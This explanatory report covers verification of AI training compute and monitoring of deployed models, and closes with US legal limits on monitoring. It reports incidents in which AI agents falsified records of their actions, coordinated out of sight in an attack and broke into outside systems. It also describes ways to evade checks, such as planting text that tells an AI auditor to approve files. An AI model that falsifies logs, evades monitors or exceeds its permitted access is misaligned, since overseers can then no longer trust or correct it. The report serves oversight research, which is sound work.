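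Inspectors could also check that a machine isn't storing a hidden model by filling its memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces. The machine can return these quickly only if the data are there. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. The servers could do no other work during the check. The engineering firm Amodo Design has run early experiments.

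All these measures apply only to sites the verifier knows about. Finding an undeclared data centre is a separate task that relies on chip records, satellites and intelligence agencies.

### Telling a fault from a violation

Rounding can make a re-run differ from the record even when the record is accurate. AI chips keep only a few digits of each number, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A chip may change the order when it handles a different number of requests at once, and the differences can build up until the model outputs a different word.

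To solve this, Cankaya proposes that the prover log the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided and the number of requests in each batch, so that the sealed computers can reproduce the same order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using an emulator not yet optimized for speed. Speed could be a problem, since one expert told Baker and colleagues that fully emulating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as much computation as using one.

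Even with exact replay, some mismatches would remain, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory or a technician can enter the wrong software version. Suppose that honest equipment produces a mismatch in 0.1 per cent of re-runs. With 3,000 checks a day, the verifier would get about three false alarms a day, or more than a thousand a year. If the prover also broke the rules in 0.1 per cent of jobs, the average would rise to six a day. Daily counts vary by about two through chance alone, so a single day with many alarms is weak evidence of cheating. Over a month, the verifier would expect roughly 90 alarms from an honest prover and 180 from this one, a difference far too large to be chance. But a month-long training run would be over by then, and the comparison works only if the two sides have measured the normal fault rate beforehand.

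Repeating the failed check on another machine is quicker. If the second re-run matches the record, the first re-run was probably at fault. If every re-run gives the same answer but the record differs, either the original chip made an error or the prover's declaration was false. Random errors should be scattered across the data centre, while false declarations are likely to cluster around a particular customer, model or group of machines.

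A prover clearly fails the check if it can't produce a record or produces one that doesn't match its hash. If the sealed computers' answers differ, none is released and an investigation begins. Cankaya leaves the form of that investigation to politicians but insists that both sides agree on it in advance, and cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous signs.

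Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond to such signs in stages. It would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the case, demand more intrusive checks, call for a temporary pause of the cluster and finally impose partial penalties. This protects an honest prover from a hasty accusation, but a dishonest one can use the early stages to gain time. A real-time system would therefore need a deadline for each stage, and perhaps an early pause when the suspected job is large.

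### How much a check discloses

Every answer that leaves the sealed environment gives the verifier some information, and a dishonest verifier would try to get more than the agreed amount. Cankaya describes a 2026 protocol, Agentic Witnessing, that limits how much each answer can reveal. An AI auditor reads the private files but can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer conveys at most two bits. Three thousand answers a day would convey at most 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. At that rate, copying a terabyte of model weights would take more than three million years.

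Short answers can still leak short secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into 128 answers, and one bit is enough to reveal whether an army uses a certain model. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter, so the two sides have to agree on both the questions and the length of the answers.

Failures can leak information too. A verifier's computer could deliberately give wrong results on some jobs and not others, and the pattern of blocked answers would carry a message at one bit per failure. The two sides would therefore have to agree on a limit for failures, set above zero to allow for accidental faults.

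A prover could also plant text in its files that instructs an AI auditor to approve them. Giving the auditor less to read can reduce this risk. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude that used only readings such as power, memory use and temperature to distinguish training from inference and estimate the model's size. The inspector has no access to customer data, but it also can't determine what the model is for.

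These limits come from calculations about separate parts of a system. Nobody has yet built a complete system, so there are no published measurements of how much one leaks under attack.

### Putting the check inside the chip

Confidential computing would make much of this extra equipment unnecessary. The processor encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It also signs a statement of which software the machine loaded, called an attestation, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier could use this to confirm that a cluster was running an approved program, such as one that logs every training run. The UK's AI Security Institute piloted a version with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model without either side exposing its secrets.

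The hardware has improved quickly. In April 2026, Ansari considered scale the main limitation because Nvidia's implementation did not yet work across several chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that also encrypted the links between chips. A frontier training run is a harder test because it spreads over many such systems. *IMMACULATE* reports that this kind of hardware runs nearly as fast as an unprotected machine, so speed is not the obstacle.

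The main weakness of confidential computing is physical attack. Companies designed it for cloud customers who worry about hackers or a prying system administrator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, explains that designers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of large models, also assumes the Nvidia and Intel hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. That is reasonable when a reputable cloud company guards the building, but not when the building's owner is the party under suspicion.

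Baker and colleagues give other reasons for caution. A graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel module in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technology in 2024. Some flaws are in the silicon itself and can be fixed only by replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A simpler idea is an on-chip meter that counts operations. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip track an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the blocks stop the chip until it receives a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The H100 already has counters of a sort, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and whoever controls the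 chip's internal software can access them.

A compute meter would give a warning almost immediately when a customer crossed a set threshold, and it would reveal very little about the customer's work. It also wouldn't show whether the customer was developing a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. The verifier would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which is difficult if they are in the country being checked.

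The third hardware approach, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a guarantee processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that wipes the keys or disables the chip if someone opens it. The processor monitors the data going in and out, so it can count operations, record what data the developer used and enforce rules that the parties can update later. Because it does much less work than the AI chip, it can be simpler and easier to vet. But the security of the approach depends entirely on that one processor and its case, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much the processor would slow the AI chip.

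Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could develop one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Cankaya is more sceptical of any processor that both sides must trust. Researchers have tampered with a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would rather put the effort into guards, inspections and duplicate computers. I expect a domestic regulator would accept FlexHEG sooner than a rival state would.

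### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private data. The prover first turns the calculation into a long list of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then sends random challenges, which a prover with false values would almost certainly fail. One common technique checks a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds of questions. The method doesn't require a sealed environment or trust in a chip maker.

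These proofs take a lot of computing time to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights takes nearly 15 minutes on a single AI chip. Checking a proof typically takes seconds or less. Proving one step of fine-tuning, a light form of further training, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving is slow partly because AI chips work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while these proofs need numbers of up to 256 bits. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value, and these can take up terabytes for a single fine-tuning step.

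Proving only a sample of forward passes would occupy a tiny share of a large fleet. At 803 seconds per proof, a chip can complete about 108 proofs a day, so 28 chips from a fleet of 200,000 could prove 3,000 forward passes a day. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need only ten times as many chips, but the estimate extrapolates from models of up to 13 billion weights, and the chips may run out of memory first. Xia and colleagues found that one fine-tuning job of that size did not fit on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory and needed one with 80.

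Proofs are also getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a result from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens (word fragments) a second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100. Per token, that is about 20 times faster than the 15-minute proof, though the two use different hardware and settings. If others can match it, proofs of inference may become routine well before proofs of training.

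*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. The prover commits to all the values that the model's artificial neurons produced, and the verifier asks to see some of them and checks that each follows from the values feeding into it. The method protects the model's weights, but both sides must know its architecture, the plan of its layers and connections, which developers often treat as a trade secret.

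Proofs, like re-runs, can show that a declared calculation was correct but not that the same chips did nothing else that day. A monitoring regime that used proofs would still need taps, chip counts and inspectors.

### What is ready, and what a treaty would need

The table compares the five approaches. The development times are from Scher and Thiergart, except those for on-chip meters, which are from Ansari.

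| Method | What the verifier must trust | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps and sealed re-runs | Its own computers, inspected cables and site security | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, ideally under 1% | Some parts tested; 1–5 years for re-runs |
| Confidential computing | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | Little loss of speed, but flawed chips may need replacing | On sale for cloud security; 1–4 years for wider use in verification |
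| On-chip meters | The chip's designer and factory | Under 1% of the chip's area | No working prototype; 1.5–4 years, then 4 more to spread |
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor and its case | Unknown loss of speed; a device for each chip or server | 2–5 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the proof software | About 15 minutes of chip time per pass for a 13-billion-weight model | Working for inference on small and medium models; very slow for training |

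Scher and Thiergart published their estimates in November 2024 and had low confidence in most of them. They also assumed political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which has not appeared in the two years since. Confidential computing now works across several chips, but there are still no computers that rival states both trust for re-runs. The estimates are best read as the time the work would take once governments decide to pay for it.

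Ansari's review of hardware mechanisms reached a similar conclusion by a different method, rating 20 mechanisms for readiness and for usefulness in four settings, from domestic regulation to a multilateral treaty. A domestic regulator can already use billing records, workload classification and a provider's power to refuse service. A treaty would rely much more on verifiable training records, on-chip meters, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches, all of which still need research. Physical inspection was an exception because it is useful for a treaty and already available.

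Ansari estimates that the critical mechanisms will take six to eight years or more in total. New chips can include them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that leverage to fade between 2032 and 2036. The mechanisms may be ready only around that time, so a delay of a few years could make the plan useless.

The ratings may overstate the mismatch, since they are one researcher's reading of the literature and the list has no separate entry for network taps. Equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres avoids the four-year wait for new chips to replace old ones. Cankaya wants it installed in weeks or months once it exists, which is ambitious for a system when no determined attacker has tested its central parts.

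To avoid relying on any one technology, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle provide evidence of compliance on its own. If three layers each had an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a violation, the chance that all three would miss it would be less than 1 per cent. They would not be fully independent if, for example, the same corrupt guards protected both the taps and the power meters. The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, though how well they work depends on whether employees can speak safely.

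Scher and Thiergart point out that access can also make up for missing technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read the code need no cryptography, but this gives up the secrecy that all these designs are meant to protect. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work still states that visits to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras could begin almost immediately.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical proposal for a quick start doesn't require access to code either. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between the groups. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. The limit would work as soon as it was installed, without samples or re-runs, and Scher and Thiergart think it could be in place within a year.

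Newer training methods make bandwidth limits less effective. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers trained it across continents and synchronised the machines only once every 38 minutes. For a model of 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, this requires sending 20 gigabytes in 38 minutes, or about 70 megabits per second, which many home internet connections can manage. A limit tight enough to prevent such training could also stop the chips from handling images and video for ordinary customers.

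## Can AI systems be monitored while people are using them?

A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it in real time, because every request passes through the company's servers. Everyone else sees much less, and once a model's weights are public, there may be nobody who can see every request.

Deployment is harder to monitor than training because it consists of many small jobs. A chatbot request occupies a few chips for seconds. Random sampling could expose a large secret training run but would almost certainly miss a single dangerous request. Baker and colleagues limit their verification scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. The scheme would therefore not cover a handful of people misusing a model.

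The content is also personal, since people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal problems. And harmful requests can look ordinary. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation that used the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, all of which an office worker might ask it to do.

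### What each observer can see

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on a developer's model, which runs on rented chips. The developer receives the text of each question but may know only that it came from the bank's account. The bank knows which customer typed it. The compute provider sees that some chips are busy, and the government sees nothing until somebody reports a problem.

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually misses |
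|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own service | Requests, answers, account and payment details | What users do with the answers; what they do on other services |
| Compute provider | The renter's identity, chip-hours, power use, network traffic | The content of requests; who the individual users are |
| Business customer | Its own users, the purpose of its product, the exchanges within it | Other customers' activity; what the same users do elsewhere |
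| State | Company reports, complaints, intelligence, whatever the law compels | Most ordinary use |

Some business customers have contracts that require the developer to delete requests once it has answered them. Automatic screening still works, but investigators have much less to read later. If a developer licenses its model to a cloud company that serves it from its own platform, the cloud company may hold the requests instead of the developer.

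Even a developer with full records sees only part of a malicious operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom confined to one platform and operators may use different AI models at different stages. Companies can partly make up for this by publishing what they find. OpenAI's October 2025 report, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, says a report by Anthropic helped OpenAI link two operations to the same actor.

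Governments often learn of misuse from the companies. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI shared information with authorities about the accounts it banned in October 2026. (China's government has further channels, through its registration, labelling and content rules.)

### Screening before the user has the answer

Developers usually screen requests with a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise a banned type of content. One classifier can check the request before the main model processes it. Another can check the answer as the main model writes it and cut it off. The main model may also refuse by itself.

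These tools can work well against a narrow danger. In 2025 Anthropic reported testing a pair of classifiers with 10,000 automated attempts to extract information about chemical and biological weapons and similar threats. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by about 0.4 percentage points and added roughly 24 per cent to the computation required, although later versions add much less.

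A small error rate still affects a lot of people. A service that handles a billion requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of them turns away a million legitimate requests daily. Blocking therefore suits content that is both very dangerous and fairly easy to recognise.

A classifier also protects only the traffic that reaches it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest safety disclosures, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed earlier. Developers can guard against such gaps by sending test requests through the system every day to see whether the classifiers stop them, and a regulator could do the same.

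### Investigating accounts afterwards

Many kinds of misuse can be detected only by looking at an account's requests together. Suppose a classifier flags 5 per cent of a propagandist's messages and 0.1 per cent of everyone else's. If a million ordinary users send 200 messages each, they will generate 200,000 false flags, too many for people to read. But if investigators review only accounts with at least three flags, they will have about 1,100 innocent accounts to examine, and they will almost certainly also examine the account of a propagandist who sends 200 messages.

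Collecting three flags at that rate takes about 60 messages on average, and by then the operator has the answers to nearly all of them. The operator can also make detection less likely by splitting the work across accounts. If 20 accounts send ten messages each, the chance that any of them reaches three flags falls to about one in five. Investigators therefore look for signs that accounts are linked. In a case study of Russian-speaking criminals, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connected the development of malicious software to one operator who managed several accounts and hid behind intermediary servers.

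One user's account can illustrate both tools. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same person had also made harmless-looking requests to edit status reports, and these reports led OpenAI's investigators to a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

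In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts used in a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russians ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, and its local employees apparently did not know who was behind it, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The employees seem to have written much of the organisation's published material themselves, so software that looks for AI-written text would have missed most of it.

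According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Russians running an influence campaign used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Those reports helped expose them. The operators took credit for some events they had not caused, so OpenAI had to compare their claims with outside evidence. A more careful group would have kept its reports off ChatGPT, and outsiders cannot count the groups that did.

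The Iranian operation shows how late an account ban can come. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* reports that the articles OpenAI found span about fifteen months, from July 2025 to October 2026, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. The ban stopped future work but did not affect the articles already published.

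### Summaries that hide individuals

Developers also want to know how people use a model in general, without employees reading private conversations. Anthropic described one method, called Clio, in 2024:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and notes its topic, leaving out names and other personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar notes.
3. The model writes a title and short description for each group.
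4. The system discards groups that come from too few people, and a further automatic check looks for private details that remain.
5. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group.

Summaries of patterns across many conversations can reveal coordinated misuse that no single conversation would. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although the individual requests looked unremarkable. A regulator could also receive such summaries and learn from them, for example, whether many people use a chatbot for medical advice.

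Reporting only on groups above a minimum size protects privacy but also hides rare events. If the minimum is 1,000 people, for example, three people planning an attack will never appear as a group. Summaries help spot trends and new kinds of abuse, but they are produced after the conversations and can't replace screening for the most dangerous requests.

### Models whose weights are public

All these tools depend on someone running the model as a service. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without an account. The developer doesn't receive their requests or the model's answers, and can't stop them by banning an account. Users can also leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing.

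A company that hosts the model for paying customers can still screen their requests, as its developer would have done, and a compute provider can see who is renting large numbers of chips. Neither can monitor a person who runs a copy on a few machines at home or in an office. A government can require tests before release, but it has no practical way to check afterwards what every user does.

Rules for hosted models can achieve only so much, because if every commercial service blocked a request, a determined user could turn to a downloaded model, provided it was capable enough. Screening hosted models is still worthwhile when they are clearly more capable than downloadable ones, but it becomes less valuable as the downloadable models catch up.

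### Models used only inside a company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed much of the recent acceleration in that research to three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not have covered these models.

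METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at its public release. METR had already tried the idea in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot covered one month, and the companies took part voluntarily.

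Anthropic separates live checks from later ones for its internal use of AI, as it does for customers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, in which software reviews what agents have done, from measures that can block an action, such as classifiers, restricted computing environments and reviews of proposed code changes. Coverage is incomplete, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

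Reviewing records after the fact can be slow, even when the company has all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers security tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems after a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered in August while preparing transcripts for METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. Simple software checked them for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The search found no other cases as serious.

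This result is reassuring, but it came seven months after the January incident. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how good such monitoring is. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

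METR's reviewers were also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. More access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) dealt with the pace of research, not monitoring, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may well be a good reason, but readers are left to rely on METR's judgement.

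### Agents that act across many services

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching websites, running programs and sending emails. A single task may involve a model from one company, a server from another and a dozen websites. Each company or website operator sees only a few steps, which may look ordinary on their own.

Agents also work fast. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during testing set up a shared message board on 8 July 2026, and that by 11 July about 700 of them were taking part in an attack on another company. A monthly report would come too late to be useful, and a legal deadline for reporting incidents doesn't help much if it starts only once the company has noticed. Explaining an incident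 takes even longer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation could last weeks or months.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures alongside real-time monitoring. The first is an agent identifier, a label that shows a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI system, and possibly which system and who is responsible for it. A label alone is easy to forge, so engineers add a digital signature. The company that runs the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to confirm which company's agent sent it. The website can then block the agent or complain to the company, which can look up the customer.

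OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025, which lets websites verify where the requests came from. Engineers have been drafting a common method for this, Web Bot Auth, through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for agents, with related work on how to identify them and control what they may do. But the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents published the same month, found that most did not, by default, tell the people and websites they dealt with that they were AI.

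Identifiers mainly help when operators are willing to use them. An agent without a signature can look like a person using a browser. Websites could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but they would first have to tell it apart from human visitors, and they would block some legitimate users by mistake.

The second aid is an activity log, which records each action with its time, the tool used and the result. Many developers already keep such logs, but they are hard to combine because the records of one task may be spread across several companies that use different formats and keep records for different periods.

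Logs also need protection from the agents they record. In the incident it investigated, METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though only in small tests. One remedy is to store the log on a separate machine that the agent can't reach and give an outside party a cryptographic commitment to each entry. Websites' records can expose entries that were false or missing from the start. If an agent's log shows 40 requests to a site and the site received 60, someone should find out what the other 20 were.

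### Which rules can be checked live

A rule is suited to live checking when software can recognise a violation from a single request or action and someone can stop it. Rules about intentions, or about patterns over weeks, generally need an audit.

| Rule | What can be checked live | What needs an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests for weapons instructions | Requests and answers on hosted services | Attempts the classifiers missed |
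| Keep the required screening switched on | Daily test requests | Whether it covered all traffic |
| Do not serve certain customers | Identity at sign-up | Front companies and shared accounts |
| Do not run covert influence campaigns | A few openly stated requests | Nearly everything else |
| Require agents to identify themselves | Signatures on web requests | Agents that posed as people |
| Limit what models do inside a company | Actions that pass through a blocking system | Whether all agents were monitored |
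| Limit the use of models with public weights | Requests to companies that host them | Private use, if a case comes to light |

In nearly every row, the company performs the live check and the government can only audit whether the company did so properly. A regulator could get closer to real-time monitoring without reading ordinary users' conversations. It could send its own test requests, receive automatic alerts when a screening system fails, or place staff inside the largest developers.

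A foreign government has far less information, since it can send test requests to a public service but can't inspect the company's records. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, including deployment, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. A drone can run its model on board, with no data centre to inspect, and few armies would let a rival examine the drone's software.

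## What can a democratic government lawfully require?

A democratic government can make companies report a good deal about their computers, as long as a statute authorises the demand and a court can review it. Most of the leading developers and compute providers are American, so American law matters most. The main limits come from two amendments to the US Constitution: the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects speech, including the choice not to speak.

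Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, applied both amendments to compute providers and concluded that the government can probably require objective figures, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. It has a much weaker legal case for demanding customers' code and data, or for asking providers to judge what a customer's model might be capable of. Lu had to reason from cases about telephones, email and child abuse images because courts had not yet settled how the Fourth Amendment applies to encrypted data in the cloud.

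### Usage figures and customers' content

The Fourth Amendment protects what a person can reasonably expect to keep private. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police without a warrant had a telephone company record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Supreme Court allowed it because the suspect had passed the numbers to the company, which recorded such information for ordinary business reasons. Lower courts have reasoned the same way about IP addresses and the address lines of emails. Lu expects courts to treat compute records the same way, since providers already keep them for billing.

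The law protects the words spoken in a telephone call more strongly than the number dialled, and Lu argues that the contents of a cloud account should have the same stronger protection. Two newer Supreme Court decisions support this argument. *Riley v. California* (2014) required a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) required one for a week of phone-location records, even though a phone company held them. The Court stressed how much such data reveal and how little choice people have about carrying a phone. A developer renting 20,000 chips has more choice than a phone user, but it also entrusts far more data to its provider.

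Encryption strengthens a cloud customer's claim to privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and sell confidential computing, so the provider may be unable to read the data. Lu compares encrypting data to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner expects privacy.

Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create an expectation of privacy. He reasoned that the Fourth Amendment controls how officials obtain a message, not whether they can understand it. He compared decrypting a file to translating a letter in a foreign language, which police may do if they obtained the letter lawfully. Lu replies that anyone can learn a language but nobody can guess a good encryption key, and that Kerr wrote before *Riley* and *Carpenter*. Even if Kerr is right, customers keep some protection, because officials would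 still have to obtain the encrypted file lawfully.

Customers might also give up their privacy by contract. In 2020 a federal court in California held that a Microsoft user who accepted the terms of service had consented to a search of his files. Ten years earlier, a federal appeals court had refused to read an internet provider's terms that way. The big cloud companies' contracts tell customers that they control their own data, so Lu doubts that a government could use those contracts to show consent.

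Pictures taken from outside raise fewer problems. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed no warrant to photograph a 2,000-acre chemical plant from the air. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court did require a warrant for a heat scan of a house, but that ruling depended on the special protection of the home. Satellite and infrared images of a data centre are therefore probably lawful.

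### When a provider becomes a government agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. A provider that finds something suspicious in a customer's files can take it to the police. But if the provider searches on the government's behalf, courts treat it as a government agent, and the search must meet the same standard as a police search. Appeals courts use different tests for this, but they generally ask whether the government compelled or encouraged the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it.

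Most of the cases concern child abuse images. Federal law requires online platforms to report any such images they find but does not require them to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when its software compared a user's files with known images, because no law required Google to run the software. In another case, Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough to support the same conclusion.

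By the same reasoning, a provider could report training runs it already knew about without becoming a government agent. But a law that made it search customers' files for signs of a dangerous model would probably make it a government agent. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers examine the models their customers train, so they would struggle to show that they were searching for their own reasons and not because of the law.

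Workload classification, which relies on signals such as power use, falls between these cases. A statute might compel a provider to run the classifier, which would suggest that the provider is acting as the government's agent. But this matters only if the classifier searches something the customer can expect to keep private, and the signals come from the provider's own equipment. A court could well allow classification on that ground, though very detailed readings would invite comparison with *Carpenter*.

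Automatic alerts create a further difficulty when software sends a customer's flagged files to an official, who opens them before any company employee has looked at them. Two appeals courts have held that the official's search then goes beyond the company's own, while two others have allowed officials to open such files. One of the stricter courts covers California and Washington, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters. A careful monitoring agency would either wait for an employee to review the files or get a warrant before opening them, and both take time.

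### Reports, opinions and backdoors

A reporting duty compels speech, so providers could object to it under the First Amendment. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court held that the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, provided the duty is not unjustified or too burdensome. A requirement to report that a customer used 20,000 chips for 30 days should easily pass this test.

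A monitoring law is more likely to survive a court challenge if it requires providers to report numbers and leaves the conclusions to officials. Courts look harder at laws that compel opinions. A provider's statement that a customer's model could help hackers is an opinion, and the provider may have no sound basis for it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

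Lu also argues that the government cannot make providers build tools to decrypt customers' data. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and encryption is part of how cloud companies present their commitment to privacy. Forcing them to write a backdoor would, on this argument, make them contradict their own message. The government would then have to show that the measure was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks the measure would fail that test, because a general backdoor exposes every customer to find a few, and those few can add their own encryption.

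This is the least certain part of Lu's analysis. The best-known dispute began in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple help unlock a gunman's iPhone. It ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way. Several scholars think that code written only to perform a function is not speech. And since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required telephone companies to build networks that police can tap. But the Act does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the key.

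### Inspections without a warrant

Compute providers have Fourth Amendment rights of their own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The city could require hotels to keep the registers, but it could not punish a hotel for refusing to hand one over unless the hotel first had a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. So although the third-party doctrine may defeat a customer's objection to sharing billing records, the provider can still object to officials searching its files at will.

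The hearing doesn't have to delay a check by much. The Court suggested that an officer could serve a subpoena on the spot and, if worried about tampering, guard the register until a judge decided. A regulator could order a provider to preserve its logs. It could also get an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without hearing from the company. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, inspectors can get one without evidence of a violation if they show that they chose the site under a neutral plan.

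Inspectors need no warrant in a few closely regulated industries. The main case is *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the rules to work, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

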